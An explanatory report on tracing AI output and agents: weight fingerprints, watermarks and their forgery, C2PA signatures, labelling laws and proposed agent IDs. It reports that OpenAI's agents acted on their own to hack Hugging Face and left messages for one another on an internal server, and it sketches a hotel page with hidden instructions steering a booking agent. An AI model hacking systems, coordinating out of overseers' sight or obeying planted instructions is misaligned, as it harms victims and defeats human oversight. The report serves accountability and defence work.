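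A similarity score doesn't tell anyone how likely a match is to be a coincidence. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate that probability. Every model has a table that represents each word or piece of a word as a list of *n* numbers. The researchers find the rotation that best lines up two models' tables, and then measure how closely this rotation resembles a simple reordering of the *n* positions. If *c* is the measure of resemblance, the probability *p* of getting such a close match from unrelated models is roughly limited by

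ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

The *n*! accounts for how many reorderings they could have picked. In one test, they gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words). With *n* = 896 and *c* = 325.9, the right-hand side is about 5,199 − 53,105, so *p* is about 10 to the power of −20,806.

That rules out coincidence, if the assumptions hold. The fingerprint is also hard to remove. Zhang and Goldstein took another small Qwen model and added random noise to its table, as large as the numbers already there. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% to 27%, where guessing gets 25%, but the match stayed at 99.8% of its maximum. They also trained four models from two random starting points on two datasets. Only the models with the same starting point matched, so shared training data did not cause a false match.

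Even so, the match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Two developers who happened to use the same random starting numbers would also produce a match. Nor does a match show that anyone did wrong, because many developers publish their weights so that others can build on them. Wang and colleagues note that most of these developers follow the licence, and that the offence in the notorious cases was claiming to have trained a model from scratch.

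Other methods have done well in tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. *Spanner* (2026) compared several methods on 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones, allowing each method to wrongly match at most 1% of the unrelated pairs. The best method, AWM, found all the related pairs, Spanner's own found 97%, and the weakest found 30%. AWM's developers had assembled the pairs, which may have favoured AWM.

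However, a test on 90 unrelated pairs can't establish a very low error rate. One mistake would be an error rate above 1%, and a method that made none could still have a true error rate of about 3%. This matters if people search for copies instead of testing a model they already suspect. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, so an error rate of 1% would produce about 50 false matches if nearly all the models were unrelated.

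### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of the network for each word. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper about the model on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba. Upcycling means expanding an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

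Each layer of these models has four attention matrices, which help determine how the model uses earlier words. To compare two models, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which gave them four sequences per model, with one value for each layer. They rescaled the sequences, stretched the shorter ones to match the longer ones, and calculated the correlation between the two models' sequences.

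The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models the researchers compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns in another part of the network, and showed that models known to be derived from others kept the patterns of the originals. They accused Huawei of plagiarism, copyright violation and fabricating its technical report, and wrote that Pangu's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct".

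Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The accusers had also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei answered that using open-source code was normal practice and that it had kept the copyright statements as the licences required (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*). That is a reasonable answer about the code, because the notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code but not that it copied the model's weights.

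Alibaba had not commented when Zhang wrote. The accusers' analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy on the Wayback Machine (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). An anonymous person claiming to work for Huawei separately alleged that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with rivals (Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*). No public ruling or independent investigation appears to have settled the matter.

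Some commenters on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations weren't enough to show that one model came from another. HonestAGI had shown that related models could score highly, but hadn't measured how often unrelated ones did. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the same method on many more pairs of models, though not on Pangu.

| Pair | Relationship | Score |
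|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version | One made from the other | 0.999 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | Same company and training process, different sizes | 0.984 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B | Independent | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Independent | 0.952 |
| Falcon 7B and DeepSeek 7B | Independent | 0.540 |

Five of Chen and colleagues' 27 independent pairs scored between 0.928 and 0.956, all above Pangu's 0.927. This would seriously undermine the accusation if the scores were on the same scale, but they may not be. Chen and colleagues describe their scores as normalised to run from 0 to 1, whereas a correlation can run from −1 to 1. If they converted the correlations in the obvious way, by adding one and halving, Pangu's score would become 0.964, slightly above all 27 independent pairs.

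The two sizes of Llama 2 would still score higher than Pangu. Meta trained them separately, so a similar design and training process can apparently produce a score this high without copied weights. However, the method was 99.6% accurate on a standard benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used. It seems to work well on clear cases, but the Pangu score falls where the evidence is less clear. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models "of unclear origin" and say their tool is not for making direct accusations.

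The correlation justified asking Huawei for training logs or early versions of the model, but not calling the engineers dishonest. Even proof that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B would have left most of the charges unsettled. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to modify and sell it if they keep certain notices. The misconduct would have been hiding the model's origin, not building on Alibaba's work.

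### Fingerprints in behaviour and false ownership claims

An investigator who can't see a model's weights can still ask it questions. This worked in 2024, when people suspected that Llama3-V, from a team at Stanford, was a repackaged version of the Chinese model MiniCPM. Zhang and Goldstein describe how investigators showed Llama3-V rare ancient inscriptions and checked whether it gave the corresponding modern characters. Few models could give the right answers unless they had learned them from the same source.

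Ordinary questions are less revealing because unrelated models often answer them almost identically. Wang and colleagues tested a method that compares the scores models assign to possible next words. It gave Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B a similarity of 0.997, but Llama 2 and its descendant Llemma only 0.84.

A developer can plant a fingerprint in advance by training the model to give unusual answers to a set of secret prompts, then try those prompts on any model they suspect. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested 1,024 planted prompts on 14 public models that had never learned them. For most of these models, the chance of giving the planted answer was below 10% on most prompts. If the chance were exactly 10% on every prompt, and independent between prompts, a model would give at least five of ten planted answers by accident about once in 600 tries. Using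 more prompts, and still requiring half the answers to match, would make an accidental match rarer.

A match on planted prompts suggests the suspect model descends from the marked one or learned from its answers. But this inference assumes the accuser is honest. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser could prepare evidence that "matched" unrelated models. Their false claims always succeeded against the kind of ownership test they studied, and one succeeded against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition.

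Later work suggests that false accusations of copying remained possible. *FIT-Print* (2025) tested such accusations against three fingerprinting methods that judge models by their answers to test inputs. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or even closer. *FIT-Print* proposes a more resistant design. Registering the test in advance isn't enough, because dishonest evidence can match models that the accuser has never seen. Running the same test on many unrelated models would help, since the evidence might match them too.

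These two studies tested whether a false claim could succeed against an honest developer, while most research on fingerprints has tested whether a thief could escape detection. False claims matter at least as much as missed thefts if people use a match to demand money or have a model taken down.

### How a text watermark works

In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple text watermark that divides the model's vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" before the model chooses each token. A secret key and the previous token determine the division, so the lists keep changing. The software slightly raises the scores of green tokens. The model can still choose a red token, and usually will when no other token fits, which makes code and exact quotations hard to mark.

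A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green. Chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is 40/7.07, or 5.66. An unmarked text of that length would contain at least 140 green tokens about once in 130 million tries. An unmarked 20-token text would contain at least 14, the same proportion, about 6% of the time. Repeated phrases make such results more common than calculated, because the test assumes that tokens are independent.

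A high score on a long text is good evidence that software using that key produced most of the wording, provided nobody forged the mark. The score doesn't identify the user or show whether they asked for a whole essay or wrote one in Korean and had it translated. It also doesn't show how much of the text they checked, if any. If a marked article contains a false claim, the mark can't show whether the model invented it or the user asked for it.

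A low watermark score is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The text may come from a model without a watermark, or someone may have paraphrased it, which breaks marks of this kind. The company that holds the key is also in an awkward position in any dispute, because anyone who can use the key to check for the mark can also use it to produce the mark.

### Why half the flagged texts can be innocent

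Suppose a detector finds 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. Many people would conclude that a flagged text is almost certainly marked, but that depends on how many marked texts there are. If 1% of texts are marked, the results for 10,000 texts would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unmarked | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Of the 194 flagged texts, 95 (about 49%) are marked. The detector is useful because a flag raises the probability that a text is marked from 1% to 49%, but a school that punished every flagged student would be wrong about half the time, even if every marked essay broke the rules.

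A stricter test solves most of this problem. A detector that flagged a text only when *z* was above 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. If it still found 95% of the marked ones, 99.7% of flagged texts would be marked. It would miss short or heavily edited texts more often.

But these error rates apply only if whoever wrote an unmarked text chose the words without regard to the green lists, so they don't cover a forger who chooses words to fool the detector.

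### Forged watermarks

Researchers knew early on that someone might imitate a watermark to frame an innocent developer. *TANGO* (2026) describes two results from 2024. In one, researchers learned enough about a watermark's green list from a modest number of marked texts to forge or remove the mark. In the other, a model trained on marked text began to produce the mark itself.

*DITTO* (2025) built on that second result to show that an attacker could exploit the inherited mark to publish text, such as fake news, that a detector would wrongly attribute to a trusted company's model. Researchers had seen the same mark as a useful way to catch people who trained their models on another company's output.

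Forgery also seems to be getting easier. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reported that a small model forged one type of watermark in 62% of attempts after learning from 100 pairs of texts. An earlier method succeeded in 6% of attempts after learning from 10,000 examples. Other watermarks may be harder to forge, so 62% isn't a general rate.

Suppose regulators run the strict detector on 10,000 abusive texts, of which 100 came from a company's watermarked model and another 100 are forgeries meant to discredit the company. The detector flags 95 of the real texts and 62 of the forgeries, while accidental matches still add less than one. The forgeries reduce the share of flagged texts that came from the company from 99.7% to about 60%. The number of forgeries is invented, but it could be high among texts that somebody wants to blame on the company.

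The accidental error rate would still look excellent if a rival had forged the watermark. The company's expert could truthfully testify that a score of 5.66 happens by chance once in 130 million texts, but that wouldn't show whether the watermark was forged.

An attacker may not need to forge anything. They can take a genuinely marked text and make it harmful by changing a few words. Five are enough to turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice. *DualGuard* (2025) describes this as a piggyback attack, and it works because developers want watermarks to survive light editing. In the 200-token example, changing five tokens could disturb about ten positions, because each token also determines the list for the next one. The expected green count would fall from 140 to about 138, and *z* only from 5.66 to 5.37.

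DualGuard proposes a watermark that can detect such changes and help trace their source, and TANGO mentions statistical tests for spotting forgeries by models that have learned the watermark. These defences may help, but only once developers have adopted them and attackers have seriously tried to beat them.

### Signed records and Nikon's revoked certificates

Signing a provenance record with a private key makes it much harder to forge. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program that follows it records facts about a file, such as the device used and later edits. It adds a digest of the image, signs the record, and attaches a certificate that links the key to an approved issuer. If anyone changes the image without making a new record, verification fails. Canon (2026) began offering news organisations a C2PA system in May 2026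 that also adds trusted timestamps.

A valid record supports the claim that a device or program with an approved key signed the file. It doesn't show that the picture or its caption is truthful, because a photographer can stage an event or give a real picture a false caption. A missing record means little, since a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's record.

Nikon's experience showed that a valid signature might not even mean that the camera took the picture. On 27 August 2025 the company released new software for its Z6 III camera that included C2PA signing, which was technically still in beta. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera could include an image taken on a Z6 III without C2PA and sign the result as authentic (PetaPixel, *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality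 Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, 2025).

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then got his camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, not a photograph of it on a screen. He did this without stealing Nikon's key or breaking the cryptography. The camera should not have signed the picture, and its genuine signature supported a false claim.

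Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued for the service. In an email quoted by PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), it wrote that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the credentials on their pictures because Nikon had no simple way to separate real photographs from fakes.

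Revocation didn't fully work either. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. The available tools for checking C2PA files also didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so the pug image still passed. When Horshack made them check for revocation, his images failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make this check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

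So a newspaper that relied on the default check would have accepted a fake after Nikon publicly withdrew its support. Anyone using a signed record as evidence needs to know which checks the software ran, and when. A picture's record can lose its value as evidence after publication, whereas the old email signatures continued to prove more than their senders wanted.

### Laws that require marks

Lawmakers have started requiring AI companies to mark their output, mainly so that people can recognise synthetic content. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), this requirement applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

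The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June and guidelines in July. According to Cobalt, companies don't have to mark content already in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

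China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may give a user content without the visible label if the user agrees to take responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

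California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and in October 2025 postponed its start to 2 August 2026. It covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, conveying the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure without revealing personal information about the user.

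In Europe a company can be penalized for leaving out the mark, so its presence suggests that the provider followed the rules. None of these laws treats a mark as proof of wrongdoing, but a mark can still start an inquiry. People who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility (ComplianceHub). If a regulator found a watermark in an article with no disclosure, the publisher might have to show that an editor had checked it.

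The Chinese and Californian marks could be used to assign blame more directly than the European one, which is required to show only that content is artificial. An investigator could follow a reference number or creation time to the provider's logs, and from there to a user's account, much as printer dots and sales records can lead to the buyer of a printer. California's limit on the public tool doesn't by itself stop the company from matching the identifier to an account, or a court from ordering the company to do so.

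Watermarks will also be most common in the output of people who use large, law-abiding services. Someone planning a fraud can run an open model on their own computer and turn the watermark off. If schools, employers or websites begin to treat a watermark as a sign of dishonesty, they will mostly catch people who had no reason to hide their use of AI.

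## How proposed AI agent IDs work

A watermark can help trace a text to the company whose model wrote it, but AI agents can do harm without publishing anything, for example by spending someone's money or breaking into a computer. Researchers argue for agent IDs mainly because the people harmed will want to know who is responsible.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) say the agents acted on their own, and use the case to argue for agent IDs.

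*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible for the attack. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked to have its credentials revoked and learned that someone had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack. So credentials meant for controlling access became evidence of who was responsible.

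Hadfield and colleagues worry that later attacks will be harder to trace. A criminal might run agents anonymously, or agents with no human principal might run themselves on poorly monitored computers. An ID may not help much then, because an agent that breaks into a system doesn't have to show one. IDs are more useful when an agent asks for something from a service that can require an ID first.

Some officials want agent IDs mainly to control access. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a speech by Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community. Cossa said that security specialists had spent years giving users and devices as little access as possible, but were now giving agents everything they needed to work independently. He wanted a common identity system, which the government did not yet have, as the basis for deciding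 what each agent may do. The article compares this to a "digital birth certificate" for agents.

An ID that helps a victim find the responsible company may not help an official decide what an agent should be allowed to access. People already want to use agent IDs for both purposes, though most of these IDs don't exist yet.

### A flight to Lisbon

Suppose Ana asks an AI travel agent to book her father a refundable return flight to Lisbon for no more than $600. A company called Tripwell runs the agent, which starts a subagent to deal with the airline. The subagent buys a non-refundable ticket for $900, and Ana demands her money back.

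The airline might want to know four things about the buyer:

- **Software:** which product made the request, and in which version
- **Instance:** which running copy of it made the request
- **Permission:** what that copy was allowed to buy
- **Principal:** on whose behalf it was buying

The passenger's name doesn't settle the last of these, since the passenger is Ana's father. The answers have different uses. Tripwell's engineers need the version to find a bug, and an investigator who suspects someone hijacked the subagent needs to know what that particular copy had read. The refund dispute depends mostly on the permission.

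The identity consultant Heather Flanagan similarly argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that people want to identify agents for several reasons, including liability, security and better service, and that these call for different information. Some don't require identification at all. In Flanagan's example of a trip that goes over budget, the airline can check that a subagent may spend $600 without learning who gave it permission.

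Today, Ana might give the agent her airline password. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* says that sharing passwords has quickly become a common way to give agents access. The agent could then do everything Ana's account allows, and the airline would see an ordinary login by Ana. Its log would list her as the buyer of the ticket, much as the phone company's log recorded the pretexter's call under the victim's account.

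### The 2024 proposal: an ID for each instance

Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, because two instances of the same system can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. They compare the ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747. An investigator can learn more from the tail number than from the model of aircraft.

An ID in this proposal contains an identifier and some attributes. The identifier could have two parts, such as `tripwell-4.2:8f3c91`. The part before the colon would identify the version of Tripwell's system, and the part after it would identify one instance of that version. The attributes could be anything useful to a party dealing with the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a document describing the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created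 this one or that it created.

In Ana's booking, the airline deals only with the subagent, but it could follow the link in the subagent's ID to the travel agent that started it. The ID wouldn't normally contain Ana's name. Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when an AI system controls critical infrastructure. Tripwell could still keep its own record of which account each instance belonged to.

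Chan and colleagues illustrate the links with an invented scam. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates subagents, possibly at several AI companies, to make them. The phone company stores each subagent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent, and then to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably have done this by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. The user could also avoid the links by choosing AI companies that didn't issue IDs, unless the phone company required an ID.

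An ID is useful to the airline only if the airline has good reason to believe it. The proposal gives four necessary conditions and names an attack that would break each of the first three:

| What must be true | How it could fail | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the one its author created | **Tampering:** someone alters the ID on its way to the airline | Encrypted connection |
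| The claimed author really created it | **ID spoofing:** someone makes up an ID and says it came from Tripwell | Tripwell's digital signature |
| The ID belongs to the instance that sent the request | **Instance spoofing:** someone attaches a real Tripwell ID to their own agent | Binding the ID to each request |
| The airline trusts the author | Tripwell is careless or dishonest | Left for later work |

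Signing only the ID wouldn't stop instance spoofing, because a dishonest ticket site could copy the signed ID from one customer's subagent and present it to the airline. Tripwell could instead sign the ID together with the details of the request, such as the flight, price, time and airline. The ticket site could still copy the signed request, but couldn't use it to buy a different ticket from another seller.

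Even if all four conditions hold, the attributes may be wrong. Chan and colleagues mention that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. An airline that followed a genuine link to an old document would read about software that no longer existed.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people. A service could accept fewer requests from agents without IDs, but they think it should still give those agents access.

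### The 2026 proposal: a registry and pseudonyms

In August 2026 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, held a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. The participants designed an ID system that begins with the principal instead of the agent instance.

Before Ana's AI travel agent deals with anyone, it registers with an independent registry, which records that it acts for Ana. It then uses a different identifier with each party it deals with, called a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. The airline might see `K71-QX` and the hotel `P04-RD`. Neither identifier contains Ana's name, and the two companies can't match their records by comparing identifiers. If the airline has a complaint, it can send `K71-QX` to the registry, which can trace it to Ana. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier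 to a car's licence plate, though a car shows everyone the same plate.

The registry also holds an "agent profile", which the agent can let others query. Hadfield and colleagues think it should normally cover:

- an "agent bill of materials", which lists the agent's provider, the AI models it uses and the tests they have undergone
- the principal's identity
- what the agent may do, and who approved it
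- anything else that matters in a particular industry, such as a short description of the agent's goal

The airline decides whether to check and how much. It could ignore identity while the subagent is only comparing fares, confirm that `K71-QX` exists before holding a seat, and look up the spending limit before taking $900. An airline that skipped checking would have nothing to send to the registry later.

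A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data, including Ana's name, in escrow and release it only through a legal process after the agent caused harm. Otherwise, the airline and the hotel could both look up her name in the profile and use it to match their records, which would defeat the purpose of the pseudonyms.

The two proposals keep the link to Ana in different places. In the 2024 version, Tripwell probably holds it, which is a problem if Tripwell has gone bankrupt or is itself to blame. An independent registry avoids this problem, but it collects the names of many companies' customers in one place, which creates other risks.

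In their 2026 proposal, Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can track how agents descend from one another and that works for agents lasting "20 milliseconds or 20 years", but they don't specify whether every subagent must register. If ten million people had agents that each started 50 subagents a day, a registry would receive 500 million registrations a day, or about 5,800 a second. Tripwell could register only the main agent and let it issue short-lived credentials to its subagents. The airline could then use the registry to trace the ticket to Ana, but it would need Tripwell's logs to find out which subagent had bought it.

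Hadfield and colleagues say that companies could start building this without new laws or a new government body, because existing and proposed standards already cover many of the parts.

### Standards that identify the software

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which company's software is making a request. The company publishes a public key on its own website, and its software signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the name of the site being visited and an expiry time, so a site that receives a signed request can't reuse it at another site. The internet company Cloudflare already checks these signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

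This would solve the old problem of scrapers posing as Googlebot, at least for companies that sign their requests. In Ana's case, the airline would learn that the request was signed with Tripwell's key, but nothing about Ana or her $600 limit. Reyzelman (2026) says in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems will show a site "who's knocking" but not whether to let the visitor in.

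The Agent Name Service, which security researchers proposed in 2025, would work like the internet's domain name system. A program would look up a name that includes an agent's provider, function and version, and receive the agent's address and a certificate for verifying the agent. The domain seller GoDaddy has built an early registry based on the idea. The service could help Ana's agent confirm it had reached the airline's real booking agent, or help the airline identify Tripwell's agent.

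The airline might also want to know which legal entity is behind the Tripwell name. Regulators introduced the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code, after the 2008 financial crisis to track which companies had traded with one another. A newer "verifiable" version attaches the code to a signed credential, so a company can prove the code is its own. Companies can already get these credentials, but using them for AI agents is mostly a proposal, and would be another case of repurposing an identifier that regulators made for something else. Private individuals like Ana don't usually have a code, so the credential would help the airline find Tripwell but not her.

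The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is more ambitious because it would give agents their own protocol for sending requests, with built-in fields for the agent's identity and authority. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and these drafts have no official standing.

### Standards that carry permission

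OAuth is the widely deployed standard behind the screens where you choose whether an app may see your calendar. Ana would log in at the airline's own website and decide whether Tripwell may book flights for her. If she agreed, the airline would give Tripwell a token, a string of characters that its software sends with each request. Tripwell would never see her password, and she could cancel the token without changing her password.

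Ordinary OAuth permissions are broad, such as "book flights". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detail, and another lets a token record both the person and the program acting for them. Together they could produce something like this:

```
For:         customer 7Q2
Acting:      flight subagent 3, started by travel agent 1
May do:      buy one refundable return to Lisbon, up to $600
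Valid:       at this airline only, for 10 minutes
```

With this token, the airline's computer could have refused to sell the $900 ticket. If it sold the ticket anyway, Ana would have a good case for a refund. The limit would protect her better than any information about who the subagent was, because it can stop the sale before the money is gone.

However, Tripwell's software has to turn Ana's instructions into those fields. If it left out "refundable", the airline would see a valid token for a purchase that Ana didn't want. The token would be good evidence of what the subagent was allowed to buy, but weaker evidence of what Ana asked for.

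A thief could also steal the token, and many tokens work for anyone who has them. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and mentions a method that ties a token to a private key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. In September 2026, NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting tokens from misuse.

### Identifying the instance, and keeping the trail

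OAuth gives each registered program a client identifier, but thousands of running copies may share it. Flanagan reports that engineers discussed this at IETF 127, a meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. The engineers had not always been precise about whether a client identifier meant a piece of software or one running copy of it.

Companies already have ways to identify programs running on their own computers. One is SPIFFE, a standard that gives a program a name and a short-lived certificate, so it doesn't need a stored password. An IETF group called WIMSE, short for Workload Identity in Multi System Environments, is drafting standards for programs that work across several systems. If Tripwell and the airline both adopted these standards, the airline might be able to tell flight subagent 3 from flight subagent 4, but the standards wouldn't show it what Ana wanted.

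The San Francisco meeting also included a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. It concerned the records left when Ana asks an agent, which asks a subagent, which asks an airline. The IETF uses these sessions to discuss possible new work, so AUDIT is at an earlier stage than a draft.

A good trail can reveal a lot about the person who started it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions reveal more than a list of the airline websites they visited. None of the companies involved needs all these details, but someone who could combine their records might learn them.

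Here is roughly what the airline could learn from each method:

| Method | Status | Software or company | Instance | Permission | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's password | Common practice | No | No | Everything her account allows | Account holder |
| Web Bot Auth | Deployed | Company with the key | No | No | No |
| Agent Name Service | Proposed, with an early registry | Provider and version | No | No | No |
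| Verifiable legal entity identifier | Deployed for companies, proposed for agents | Company | No | Sometimes a person's role | Only an organisation |
| OAuth token | Deployed, with some additions in draft | Registered program | Only with an addition | Yes | Account or pseudonym |
| WIMSE | Draft | Program | Possibly | No | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Proposed | System and version | Yes | Optional | Usually not |
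| Hadfield and colleagues | Proposed | In the profile | Unclear for subagents | In the profile | Pseudonym, traceable by the registry |

Most of these methods can work together. Tripwell could sign its requests with Web Bot Auth and include an OAuth token, so the airline would learn which company sent the requests and what permission it had. The airline would still have to decide which companies to trust.

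### NIST's position

NIST says agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system operating them. Under this advice, Ana's agent would never log in as Ana. NIST also warns against running an agent on a person's computer under that person's account, because the agent's actions would then look like the person's.

Tripwell could have avoided the dispute by asking Ana to approve the $900 ticket. NIST accepts that such approvals can help, but warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending a person login requests until that person approves one. If Ana had stopped reading the requests, an approval in the log would be poor evidence that she had agreed to the price.

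NIST expects to build mainly on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. It thinks these already suit many uses inside companies, where the same organisation controls the agent and the systems it works on. It is less confident about consumer uses. The airline doesn't control Ana's agent, and may not be able to tell it from a person if she has shared her password with it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials for agents that would be bound to their users, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

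NIST's project won't start with cases like Ana's. It is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. An airline that sells to the public will mostly deal with such agents. NIST has not issued a standard for agent IDs. It published a paper asking for advice in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

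### When one agent becomes several

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be temporary or fixed. This is difficult to answer because, while Ana's father remains one person all his life whatever happens to his passport, Tripwell can copy an agent in the middle of a task, run both copies, change one of them and later combine them.

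Chan and colleagues suggest rules for when an agent's ID should change. If Ana closes her conversation with the agent and reopens it the next day, the agent should keep its ID, because its history still affects what it does. If she asks for a different answer and then continues from both answers, the two branches can behave independently, so each should get its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. If her agent merges with her sister's to plan the trip, the combined agent should get a new ID with links to both originals, since they may carry on separately. If Tripwell changes the underlying model, the part of the ID that identifies the system should change too.

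These rules depend on Tripwell noticing what has happened. Ana could copy her old conversation into a new session by hand, and the new instance would have no link to the old one. Tripwell could look for copying by comparing what users type, but Chan and colleagues think such an invasive check may be appropriate only when the stakes are high.

Copying an agent also causes problems with keys and permissions. If Tripwell copies an agent together with its private key, the airline can't tell the copies apart by their signatures. Copying the spending permission is worse. If the agent makes ten copies to search ten airlines, and each has a token to spend $600, together they could spend $6,000. One airline can refuse to accept the same token twice, but it can't see what the copies are buying elsewhere. Dividing the budget gives each copy $60, which won't buy a ticket to Lisbon. Tripwell would do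 better to let all ten search and give permission to buy only to the one that finds the best fare.

After an incident, an investigator may need to know when an agent's copies separated. Suppose Ana's agent read a hotel's web page at noon, and the page contained hidden instructions to buy the most expensive flight. A copy made at 11:55 would be unaffected, but one made at 12:05 would have the instructions in its history. Both copies would be linked to the same ancestor, so a record of that link would be little use without the time of copying. Chan and colleagues suggest that future identifiers might refer to an instance during a particular period.

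Agents can also influence one another without copying. According to Willison, OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on an internal server in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and agents running a newer model could read them. An ID for every agent might have shown which one sent a request, but the idea behind the request could have come from another agent.

What counts as the same agent therefore depends on what action someone wants to take. Suppose the airline wants to ban the agent that bought the $900 ticket. If it bans the instance, Tripwell can start another with a new ID in seconds. If it bans the software, it turns away all of Tripwell's other customers. It could ban every agent that acts for Ana, but it would need an identifier that stays with her across agents, and she may have done nothing wrong.

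## Whether the history predicts misuse of agent IDs

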